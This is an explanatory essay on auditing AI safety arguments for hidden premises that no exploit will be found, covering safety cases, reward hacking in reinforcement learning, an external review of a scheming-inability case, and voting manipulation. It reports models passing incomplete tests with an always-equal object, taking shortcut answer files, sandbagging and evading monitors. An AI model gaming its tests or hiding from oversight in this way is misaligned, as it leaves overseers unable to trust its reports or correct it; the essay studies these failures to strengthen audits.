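# Auditing AI safety arguments for the hidden assumption that no exploit will be found

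## Safety arguments and the assumption that a search will fail

An AI safety argument is meant to show that an AI system will not cause unacceptable harm in a particular use. Developers make such arguments when they decide whether to train or release a model, and boards, outside reviewers and regulators may have to judge them. Many of these arguments depend on an unstated assumption that if the system has a loophole, nothing will find it. The assumption can be about the model itself, its training process or an outside attacker. An auditor checks for it by writing the argument out, finding the steps that hold only if a search fails, and judging how hard a search those steps could withstand. The method borrows from safety engineers, who have long set out such arguments for review, and from computer security experts, who have long dealt with opponents looking for flaws.

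### Safety cases and their premises

A safety case is a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces their spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics doubted that fixed design rules made developers examine safety thoroughly. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer's argument persuades them otherwise. A safety case defines what would count as safe enough, argues that the system meets that standard, gives evidence, and states the conditions under which the argument holds.

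Suppose a parent makes a similar argument about a locked medicine cabinet. The claim is that a four-year-old will not get at the medicines. The evidence is that the door held when the parent pulled hard on it, and that the lock has five dials of ten digits each, so only one combination in 100,000 opens it. The argument also takes three premises to be true: the adults always close the lock, the child does not know the combination, and the child will not hit on it by playing with the dials. If any one of these is removed, the conclusion no longer follows, so each is a load-bearing premise. Arbital's *Flag the load-bearing premises*, a short entry on a wiki about AI alignment, uses this term and advises anyone who answers an objection with "that will be fine, because of Y and Z" to mark Y and Z as propositions that may need their own debate.

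The premise about playing with the dials is true of a four-year-old with an idle afternoon and probably false of a fifteen-year-old with a free weekend, although the cabinet is the same. It is a search-dependent premise, meaning one that holds only if some optimizer fails to find an exploit that exists or may exist. An exploit is an action or input that meets the letter of a rule, test or safeguard but defeats its purpose, as a guessed combination does. An optimizer is any process that searches among options for those that score well, such as a training run, a model planning its actions, or a human attacker. The teenager and the small child differ in their search budget, which is the attempts, computing power, time, knowledge and skill available to the search.

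AI safety cases rely heavily on assumptions that a search for exploits will fail. Feakins and colleagues criticize the AI literature for presenting a system as safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it at deployment. In aerospace, they point out, engineering decisions throughout development make a system safe to deploy, and tests in which planes do not crash are only one part of the case. Developers can at least state how much future improvement their argument allows for. The illustrative safety case in Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and for a stated amount of further training. Once developments exceed those allowances, the developer has to write a new case.

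### What "nobody will find an exploit" can mean

People who call a system secure may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A safety argument may rest on the claim that no exploit exists. This claim is about the system alone, so if it is true, no searcher will find an exploit, however skilled.

People who say that no exploit will be found may mean that exploits exist but are rare, so that only a tiny share of the inputs the system could receive, or of the actions a model could take, do any damage. Ordinary testing can check this claim fairly directly, because a long run of tests without failures puts an upper bound on how often failures occur, provided that the tests resemble real use.

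They may instead mean that exploits exist but that this searcher, with this budget, will not find one. This claim depends on the searcher as well as the system, so a newer model, a longer training run or a leaked description of the safeguards can make it false even if the system does not change.

The usual mistake is to collect evidence of rarity and then treat the other two claims as settled. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains the gap by comparing bridges with ciphers. A bridge engineer searches through designs until one stands up, whereas a cryptographer needs a design that will withstand every attack within the opponent's reach. The failure of all attacks so far makes this probable but doesn't prove it.

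### Why rarity does not protect against search

Let p be the chance that a single try hits an exploit. One try misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the cabinet, p is 1 in 100,000. A child who sets the dials at random 100 times has about a 0.1% chance of opening it, which most parents would accept. The chance rises to 63% at 100,000 random tries and 99.995% at a million. No child could make a million tries, but a training run can. If each attempt at a coding task had the same 1 in 100,000 chance of fooling the tests, a run of a million attempts would almost certainly fool them at least once, and about ten times on average.

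The formula still overstates the protection a safeguard gives, because it assumes the searcher learns nothing from failure. Suppose the lock is cheap and each dial clicks faintly at the right digit. The teenager can solve one dial at a time and open the cabinet after at most 50 settings. Fifty blind guesses would have had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. The proportion of working combinations is 1 in 100,000 in both cases, but now the teenager can use a wrong guess to decide where to look next.

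Arbital describes a real type of attack on a program that checks a password character by character and stops at the first mistake. The program takes slightly longer to refuse a guess when the opening characters are right, so an attacker who times enough refusals can recover the password piece by piece, even if the program provably never replies with anything but yes or no.

Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017. A system that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a source unrelated to the flaw could send a billion inputs a second until the end of the universe without hitting one, but someone who understands the system might construct one deliberately.

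### Why an optimizer needs no ill will

Computer security practitioners call the habit of mind behind these examples the security mindset. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalled opening a toy ant farm that contained no ants, only a card on which the buyer wrote an address for the company to send them to. A friend was surprised that ants could be sent by post, but Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address a stranger wrote on the card.

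Yudkowsky divided this mindset in two. People with ordinary paranoia imagine attacks and block them one at a time, for instance by hiding the file that holds users' passwords. People with the deeper skill distrust their own assumptions, so they store only a one-way hash of each password, which makes security depend much less on nobody reading the file. He also wrote in his dialogue that "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." The danger comes from any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes, because it can reach states of the system that the system's designers never imagined.

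Reinforcement learning, a standard way of training AI models, is a process of this sort. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the designers assume that only correct programs can pass their tests. If that is true, no amount of training will make it false. But if it is false, and a program that fools the tests scores as well as a correct one, training will reinforce the trick whenever the model produces it. A model that is better at working out how its surroundings behave is more likely to produce it. The designers would then be safer with a weaker learner, just as they would be safer with a weaker opponent, even though nothing in the process is intended to harm them.

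Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) observed this in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes, and measured its real performance with a complete set not used in training. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while the rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. In one sequence, 40 steps into training, the model answered a sorting problem with an object that reports itself equal to anything, and its written reasoning described this as a correct solution. By step 140, the model wrote in its reasoning that the object sorted nothing but would pass the tests anyway. By the end of training, close to 65% of the model's solutions passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones. The researchers also found that larger models trained in this way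 began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them.

The evidence on whether stronger models cheat more is mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' results on visible and held-out tests and found smaller gaps for stronger models, though no model's gap was zero. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that cheating declined with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models, though they allowed that it might only have moved to tasks harder than those in their benchmark. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a weak AI grader scored the answers, undeserved credit grew at a comparable rate in models of three sizes. Greater capability may make exploits easier to find but also make honest solutions easier, which leaves less reason to use an exploit. An auditor cannot assume that the second effect will outweigh the first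 in the case at hand.

Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, turned this concern into a test for proposed AI designs. A design is robust to scaling up if its safety does not depend on the system being too weak to do something. One way to check is to imagine that the system fully maximized whatever it is optimizing for. A design is robust to scaling down if its safety does not depend on the system being strong enough, and robust to relative scale if its safety does not depend on two parts being evenly matched. For example, if one component proposes plans and another looks for faults in them, a stronger proposer may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. A search-dependent premise usually fails the test for scaling up, and a grader that has to keep pace with the model it grades fails the test for relative scale. Garrabrant wrote that robustness of this kind is very hard to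 get, and that people may have to depend on systems that lack it and take care not to push them too far.

### The model that never looks

Some researchers think the comparison with security is misleading. Quintin Pope develops this objection in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). A filter that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt to it. A training method that gives a model good values 99% of the time does not decay like this, because the training algorithm is not an adversary. Pope also argues that good character does not require perfect robustness. Anyone would act badly under extreme enough pain or exhaustion, and what matters is whether a person or an AI steers towards such situations or away from them. Pope grants that users attack deployed models and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, but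 on this view a well-trained model may not exploit loopholes because it does not look for them.

The objection is a good one against the stronger claims in this literature. A critic commenting on Arbital's article distinguished the modest advice to assume that a maximizer might maximize very well from the far more speculative idea that ordinary training may produce a malicious superintelligence. An audit needs only the modest advice. The claim that the model will not look for an exploit is a premise about how the model is disposed to behave in particular circumstances, and safety arguments often depend on it.

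How often a model takes shortcuts depends on the task, its training and its instructions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, multi-step computer tasks with shortcuts available, such as a file of precomputed answers in a neighbouring folder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took none on the standard tasks. On harder versions, which had the same shortcuts but required more work to complete honestly, they took them in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases, respectively. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but the rate rose for all 13 models. Training made a larger difference. DeepSeek-V3 exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same architecture and initial training but then went through heavy reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. In the text games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), instructions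 to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

This kind of evidence is unavailable for the most dangerous options. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that relying on an AI's motives means exposing it to harmful options and trusting it to reject them, and that nobody can check directly whether it will do so in the real case without taking the real risk. If a safety argument assumes that a model never looks for exploits, an auditor should therefore ask on which tasks, under how much pressure and after what training anyone has observed this behavior.

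## Writing the argument out and finding its unstated premises

Developers often spread a safety argument across a technical report, test results and meetings, and rarely list its premises. Readers then supply the missing premises without noticing. An auditor begins by writing the argument out so that the missing premises are visible.

Suppose a company trains a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software with little supervision. In each of 10 million training episodes, the agent gets a programming task, hands in code, and earns a reward if the code passes tests that it never sees. The company concludes that the agent learns to do what it is asked, and gives four reasons:

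- T1: Code that passes the hidden tests does what was asked, with rare exceptions.
- T2: The agent does not know how the grader works.
- T3: The agent cannot reach the test files.
- T4: A red team, people assigned to break the system before others do, made 2,000 attempts and found no way to pass without doing the task.

This is the hidden-test argument. All four statements could be true, and the auditor wants to know whether the conclusion would then have to be true.

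### Narrowing the claim

"The agent learns to do what it is asked" is too vague to check, and after a failure the company could say that the claim never covered that kind of failure. The auditor therefore ties the claim to a specific system, setting, harm and period. For example, it could say that for the next six months, or until someone retrains it if that is sooner, this version of the agent, with its present tools, will not add code to the company's billing software that passes the tests but fails to do the task. The company should also state how many such failures it would accept.

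The period matters because most assumptions fail eventually. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army's long-range planning. Dewar and colleagues point out that every assumption is vulnerable if the planner sets no time horizon. If an auditor leaves the period open, they can always object that some future model will break the safeguard, and the developer has no way to answer that objection.

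A claim narrowed to six months of billing software does not cover customers who would use the agent to program medical devices. If the company plans to sell the agent to those customers, it needs another argument.

### Making the conclusion follow

The premises of a safety case usually make its conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter method for critical systems of all kinds. They want every step in a finished case to be deductive, so that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The premises can still be uncertain, but anything that could break the argument has to appear as a premise that someone can challenge.

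One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples is about software testing. An engineer might argue that a test campaign is sound because the procedure and the means of judging the results are sound and the team tested the actual software. The conclusion does not follow until the engineer adds that nothing else could spoil the tests. They call such an added premise a side claim, and it needs evidence like any other premise. If nobody can yet word the missing premise, they suggest writing "something missing here" as a placeholder so that the gap stays visible.

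The hidden-test argument has at least three gaps. One is that T1 allows exceptions, so the company must add the premise that training will not find an exception and reward it often enough to teach the agent to use it. The company had relied on this search-dependent premise without writing it down.

Another unstated premise is that the red team would have found any exploit the agent could find during training. T4 supports the argument only if this is true. The red team made 2,000 attempts, and the agent gets 5,000 episodes for each one.

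Finally, all four premises are about training, while the conclusion is about what the agent does for its users afterwards. The company must add the premise that the agent will behave with users as it did when it was being graded.

An auditor should add the weakest premise that closes each gap. The company does not need to claim that the hidden tests have no exploits at all, and that claim would be easy to refute. A developer can fairly reject an audit that refutes premises the argument never relied on.

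### Negating each premise

The auditor next supposes each premise false in turn and checks whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the premise is load-bearing. The test comes from Assumption-Based Planning, where Dewar and colleagues called an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. In a 2002 book with the same title, Dewar changed "important" to "load-bearing".

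When Dewar and colleagues examined a draft of future Army doctrine, they identified 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. One of the 23 was that the Army would fight alongside the forces of other nations. The Army had spent a great deal preparing for this, but the assumption was not important because the Army would operate the same way if it fought alone. An unstated assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the doctrine was in serious trouble without it. The amount of money and effort a developer has put into a safeguard is therefore a poor guide to whether the safety argument depends on it.

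The hidden-test argument clearly needs T1, because training rewards the wrong thing if passing code often fails to do the task. It also clearly needs T3, because an agent that could open the test files could copy out the expected answers. It needs T2 less obviously, because T1 allows exceptions and an agent that understood the grader could look for them. If passing code always did what was asked, the argument would not need T2, since even an agent that knew everything about the grader could pass only by doing the task.

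T4 is different because it reports evidence. If the red team had never tried, the conclusion might still be true, but the company would have less reason to believe it. If the red team had found a trick, the company would have to fix the tests or withdraw the claim.

An auditor who negates premises one at a time can miss a pair that back each other up. Suppose the company also claimed that a monitor would catch any agent that opened the test files. The argument would then still hold if either T3 or the claim about the monitor were false, but not if both were. The auditor should negate such premises together as well as separately.

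Unstated premises are harder to test because somebody has to notice them first. Dewar and colleagues looked for them behind a plan's choices. An army that stresses attack over defence, for instance, must believe something about the world that makes attacking worthwhile. Similarly, the company's choice to reward test results instead of paying engineers to read every answer makes sense only if the tests are a good substitute for a reader. Dewar also recommends showing an outsider the list and saying that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. Dewar says some of the most critical hidden assumptions are found this way, when a newcomer mentions something that seems too obvious to need saying.

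### Listing the defeaters

After writing out the premises, the auditor lists defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) gives the usual names for them. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. If the grader's error messages quote lines from the test files, that rebuts T3. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, for instance that the red team worked on an older version of the grader. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference. For instance, even if the red team's report is accurate, it may not follow that 10 million episodes of training will find no exploit.

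Bloomfield and Rushby add a useful check on evidence. They ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One popular measure, where c is the claim and e the evidence, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The strength of evidence for a claim can be measured by taking the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, subtracting the probability of seeing it if the claim is false, and dividing by the sum of the two. The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the claim is that the hidden tests have no exploit, and that the red team would have a 20% chance of finding an exploit if there were one. The red team is certain to find nothing if the claim is true and has an 80% chance of finding nothing if it is false, so the measure is (1 − 0.8)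 / (1 + 0.8), or about 0.11. The clean result is weak evidence because the company would probably have got it even if an exploit existed. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against exact figures here and prefer rough grades such as low, medium and high, since people have to guess the probabilities.

A developer can refute a defeater, remove it by changing the system or the argument, or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to make cyberattacks much worse. They explain that under this method, an unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top-level claim. The rule is strict, but it stops a developer from using many good results to hide one serious flaw.

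Some engineers instead count how many defeaters, or objections to the argument, they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation that gives this number out of the total. The score is easy to misread. A team that thinks of two objections and answers both scores two out of two, which looks better than the 18 out of 20 scored by a more thorough team.

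People are also bad at finding faults in their own arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false. A countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

### Diagrams and numbered lists

Safety engineers usually present their arguments as diagrams. In claims-argument-evidence notation, the main claim is a box at the top of a tree, and an explicit argument connects each claim to the smaller claims or evidence beneath it. A numbered list like T1 to T4 takes less work to write and revise. Anyone can read it, and it's easier to see whether the conclusion follows.

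A diagram shows more clearly than a list what each piece of evidence is for. The list puts T4 next to T1 as though they were the same sort of statement. In a diagram, the company would have to connect T4 to a claim about what training can find, and would discover that it had never stated one. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published cyber safety case that connects evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between.

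But a diagram can also make a thinly supported argument look rigorous. It seems best to start with a numbered list while you are still adding and changing premises, and to draw the diagram once there is so much evidence that readers could lose track of it.

### A review of DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developers did not intend. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its motives. In April 2026 an outside team published a critique, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case with the Assurance 2.0 framework. They had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether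 the company had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision.

The core of the argument fits in three lines:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and how people are using it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
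3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm.

The conclusion follows, but it depends heavily on the word "both". If a model needs both stealth and awareness to do severe harm, DeepMind only has to show that one is missing. If either ability would be enough, DeepMind has to show that both are missing. If a model could do severe harm with neither, tests of stealth and awareness cannot establish the conclusion.

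The reviewers thought the argument was wrong to assume that a model would need both stealth and situational awareness. A stealthy model without situational awareness might find everything it needed to know in its instructions, and a model with awareness but little stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind rebuild the argument so that it no longer rested on the absence of just one ability.

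The reviewers also disputed the claim that a model would need as much stealth as the most skilled humans. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to get past it. Its diagram cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy.

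They offered two counterexamples. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In each case, a single bad change got through ordinary controls without anyone needing unusual stealth.

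These examples are weaker than they look because both were accidents, while DeepMind's text is mostly about deliberate, hidden harm. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. However, the top claim in DeepMind's diagram was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. The claim did not mention scheming, and the reviewers understood that DeepMind had intended this broader wording. The CrowdStrike accident is therefore a fair counterexample. It also shows that ordinary oversight can miss a disastrous change, which matters if someone makes such a change on purpose.

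The top claim was imprecise in other ways. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model with its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" might have meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had set no threshold for severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose one. It had extended the case to immediate successor models within four months, but gave no measurable condition under which the case would lapse.

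DeepMind supported its second premise with five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. Nine of the situational awareness tests required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They thought two of the stealth tests gave meaningful support, one on covering tracks and one on evading a monitor.

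Overall, the reviewers judged that the results moderately confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks. They thought the results only weakly confirmed that it lacked them in deployment, where tools, memory and information in its instructions might make up for what the model lacked on its own. These grades are informed opinions, which the reviewers gave in words because any figures would have been highly subjective. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful.

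The team also wrote three counter-cases, meant to show that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion rather than that severe harm would occur. In the first, the team argued that the tests could not support the conclusion, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. In the second, it argued that DeepMind relied on human oversight without describing it, although AI systems can work faster than employees and produce more than people can read. In the third, it argued that testing a product is never enough without assurance about the organization behind it, such as its control over model updates and its protection of the testing software from the model itself.

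It is hard to say how much of this came from the method. The reviewers first read the case separately, without a set structure, and their initial doubts already included many of the later findings. DeepMind had acknowledged 10 of the 20 defeaters on their final list. It maintained that the case would still hold for the near future, but did not quantify the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. The structured review attached each doubt to a particular premise, which makes it much harder to acknowledge a doubt and then carry on as before. Bloomfield co-created Assurance 2.0, so readers may want to discount the complaints about notation, but the problem with "both" does not depend on any notation. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do, which made such a close examination possible.

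### Whether a long list makes any claim look improbable

Writing out premises can seem unfair to the developer, because a hostile auditor could keep splitting them until any claim looked very unlikely. The hidden-test argument began with four premises and now has seven. If the premises are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all are true falls from 66% to 48%.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this mistake with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

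The forecaster should have estimated each probability on the assumption that Trump had already passed the earlier stages, since a candidate who can do that is probably stronger than expected. One stage also turned out to be unnecessary, because Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. And people tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so every stage they add lowers the product.

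The premises of a safety argument are often related. An agent that cannot reach the test files has fewer ways to learn how the grader works, so T2 is more likely to be true if T3 is. If T1 to T4 each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four hold could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, depending on how closely they are linked. The lower figure comes from adding the four 10% doubts and subtracting the total from 100%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding doubts in this way, as a cautious rule, when a case has steps that are not deductive.

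Some arguments do fail if any one premise fails, though, and an auditor does not make them weaker by counting the premises. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in a seven-component fragment of the cyber safety case required about 99.3% confidence in each component. They assumed that the components were independent and that the argument needed all of them, and they noted that a case with several separate lines of support might do better.

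The opposite claim, that the coding agent will learn to cheat, also depends on several premises, as Arbital points out. An exploit must exist, training must find it, the rewards must be frequent enough to make cheating a habit, and the agent must carry that habit into its work. In fairness, an auditor who questions the company's premises should write these down too and ask how likely they are.

Auditors are prone to the reverse mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that listing enough ways for something to happen, and slightly overestimating the probability of each, can make it look almost certain. A list of 20 defeaters can have this effect even if most of them are variations on the same worry or would hardly matter if true. The auditor should therefore group the defeaters that would be true or false together,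 and say which ones would change the decision if true.

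## How to recognise a premise that depends on a failed search

A premise that depends on a failed search usually reads like a plain fact about a model or its surroundings, with no mention of a search. Most such premises take one of six forms.

| Form | Typical wording | Hidden claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Testing found none" | "The red team found no way past the filter." | The red team would probably have found a way if there was one. |
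| "It does not know" | "The model has no information about the monitor." | The model will not learn, work out or guess enough to matter. |
| "It is not able" | "The model fails our hacking tasks." | Nobody will draw out more ability than the testers did. |
| "It would be too hard" | "Finding a harmful input is computationally infeasible." | No method within the searcher's budget works on the cases that matter. |
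| "There is no way out" | "The test machine has no internet access." | The developer knows every path out and has closed it. |
| "It has been proved" | "A formal proof shows that the protocol is secure." | The theorem covers the harm in question, and the real system meets its assumptions. |

Rewording a premise to mention a search often shows whether the premise depends on one. "There is no way out" becomes "we have found no way out", and "the model is not able to do this" becomes "the model did not do this when we tried". If the developer's evidence supports only the reworded version, the premise depends on a failed search.

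Claims of hardness, isolation and proof are easier to miss than claims about clean tests, secrets or inability, because they seem to leave no exploit to find.

### Too hard: the example of strategic voting

A voter who sees that her favourite candidate has no chance may get a better result by ranking her second choice first. Voting theorists call it manipulation when a voter reports false preferences and gets an outcome she truly prefers. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any voting rule with at least three possible winners allows manipulation in some situation, unless one voter alone decides the result. An election designer therefore cannot claim that such a rule has no exploit.

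In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed a second defence against manipulation, which is that a voter may be unable to compute a manipulation even when one exists. They cautiously assumed that the manipulator knows how everyone else will vote. Under many common rules, her task is easy. She ranks her preferred candidate first, then fills each lower place with anyone who can go there without stopping that candidate from winning. If nobody fits in some place, her candidate cannot win. This works for plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first places wins, and for the Borda count, where candidates get points for their position on each ballot.

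The method fails for second-order Copeland, a rule that resembles the tie-breaking rules of chess federations. The winner is the candidate who does best in one-to-one contests against the others, and a tie goes to the candidate whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Under this rule, moving one candidate up the ballot can help a rival who beat that candidate, so the voter can't decide her ranking one place at a time. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that deciding whether she can manipulate the result is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in a large class whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a method guaranteed to solve any NP-complete problem quickly, and computer scientists widely take this as evidence that none exists. The premise that manipulation is hard therefore also depends on a failed search, although many capable people have carried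 it out.

Bartholdi and James Orlin soon proved a similar result for single transferable vote, which Ireland uses to elect its president. Voters rank the candidates. Officials eliminate whoever has the fewest first places, pass those ballots to each voter's next choice, and repeat until someone has a majority. Single transferable vote seemed to them to be the only voting scheme in use that resisted manipulation in this way.

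These proofs concern the worst case. Assuming that NP-complete problems are hard, they show that no fast method works for every election, but not how many elections are difficult. A rule can be NP-hard to manipulate, meaning at least as hard as an NP-complete problem, even if only one election in a million is difficult. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged this. They would have preferred a rule that was reliably hard to abuse, as a good cipher is, but thought that proving this was beyond the complexity theory of the time. They also accepted that effective shortcuts would make their idea less useful in practice.

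A search is also easier when there are few options. A voter with three candidates can try all six rankings. In *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang noted that some earlier hardness results assumed an unlimited number of voters and candidates, which few real elections have.

#### Rules that are usually hard to manipulate

Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, asked whether a sensible voting rule could be hard to manipulate in, say, 99% of cases. They described a simple attack. The manipulators choose any ballots and see who would win, say Ann. Then, for each other candidate in turn, they rank that candidate first and Ann last and run the count again, stopping when the winner changes.

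The attack always works if the manipulators can make either of two candidates, Ann and one other, win but nobody else, and if Ann does not win when they rank the other candidate first and her last. Conitzer and Sandholm argued that most elections open to manipulation should meet both conditions. Voters expect a high ranking to help a candidate, and in a large electorate three candidates will rarely be close enough for a few votes to elect any one of them.

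They also checked this by simulation, drawing 1,000 manipulable elections at a time. With three candidates and votes that leaned slightly towards a common ranking, nearly all the elections met the conditions once the electorate was large. With completely random votes, the share was still above 70% for every common rule they studied. The share was lower for single transferable vote with five candidates, though their method probably underestimated it.

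The manipulators only need to run the count repeatedly, without understanding the voting rule. A rule with a slow count would not help much, because officials need a program that works in practice and the manipulators could use it too. Much like the manipulators, a training run needs only the grader's scores.

Conitzer and Sandholm called computational hardness a "leaky barrier" at best, though presumably better than none. They mention an exception to their result, a rule that counts a ballot only if part of it encodes the solution to a difficult factoring problem. This rule would be hard to manipulate, but honest voters would also have to solve the problem. A developer who claims that a safeguard is hard to beat should be able to explain why legitimate users don't face the same difficulty.

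#### How often a blind attempt succeeds

*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) proved that with three candidates and random votes, a voter who changes her ballot at random has a non-negligible chance of getting a result she prefers. The exceptions are rules close to a dictatorship and rules under which one candidate almost never wins. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) extended the result to four or more candidates for rules that treat all candidates alike, and concluded that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely".

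Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the requirement of equal treatment. Take n voters and k candidates, and let ε be the smallest share of possible sets of ballots on which someone would have to change the result to make the rule impossible to manipulate. Choose a voter at random and shuffle four neighbouring candidates on her ballot. The chance that she gains is at least

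ε¹⁵ / (10⁴¹ n⁶⁸ k¹⁶⁷)

Theorists call the chance non-negligible because this bound falls as a fixed power of n and k, which is much slower than an exponential fall in large elections. But with ten voters, four candidates and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed chance is only about 3 in 10²²⁵. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimize them, so the true chance may be vastly higher.

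The theorem rules out a general guarantee that manipulation becomes exponentially rare as elections grow, at least when votes are random. It does not show that anyone can manipulate a particular election. A bound on how a quantity grows shows little about a system of a given size until someone fills in the constants, whether a developer cites the bound to argue for safety or a critic cites it to argue against.

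Friedgut and colleagues gave other reasons not to abandon the hardness defence. Real votes are far from random, and perhaps only a few voters can find a manipulation.

#### Trying it

Walsh (2010) tested the defence in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*. The best worst-case bound available to him allowed the work of finding a manipulation to grow by a factor of 1.62 with each extra candidate, which comes to more than 10²⁶ for 128 candidates. In his experiments with random votes, the factor was about 1.008.

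Walsh also generated votes that resembled one another, and sampled real votes from two sources: ten teams of scientists who had ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft, and a university committee that had ranked candidates for a job. In almost all of the millions of elections he tried, his program easily found a manipulation or proved that none existed.

Often there was no exploit to find. As the number of voters grew, a single voter became less likely to be able to change the result. Those elections were safe mainly because exploits were rare, and the difficulty of finding one added little. A developer who credits that difficulty for the safety will misjudge what happens when circumstances change. For example, a group of voters acting together can change the result far more often, and Walsh found that larger groups also needed less computation.

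The search method mattered as well. With 128 voters and 128 candidates, an existing algorithm took nearly two hours on average. Walsh's version took three minutes with the same voting rule and computer, because it skipped branches that could not succeed and stopped at the first success. An estimate of difficulty based on today's best known method can become outdated as soon as someone improves that method.

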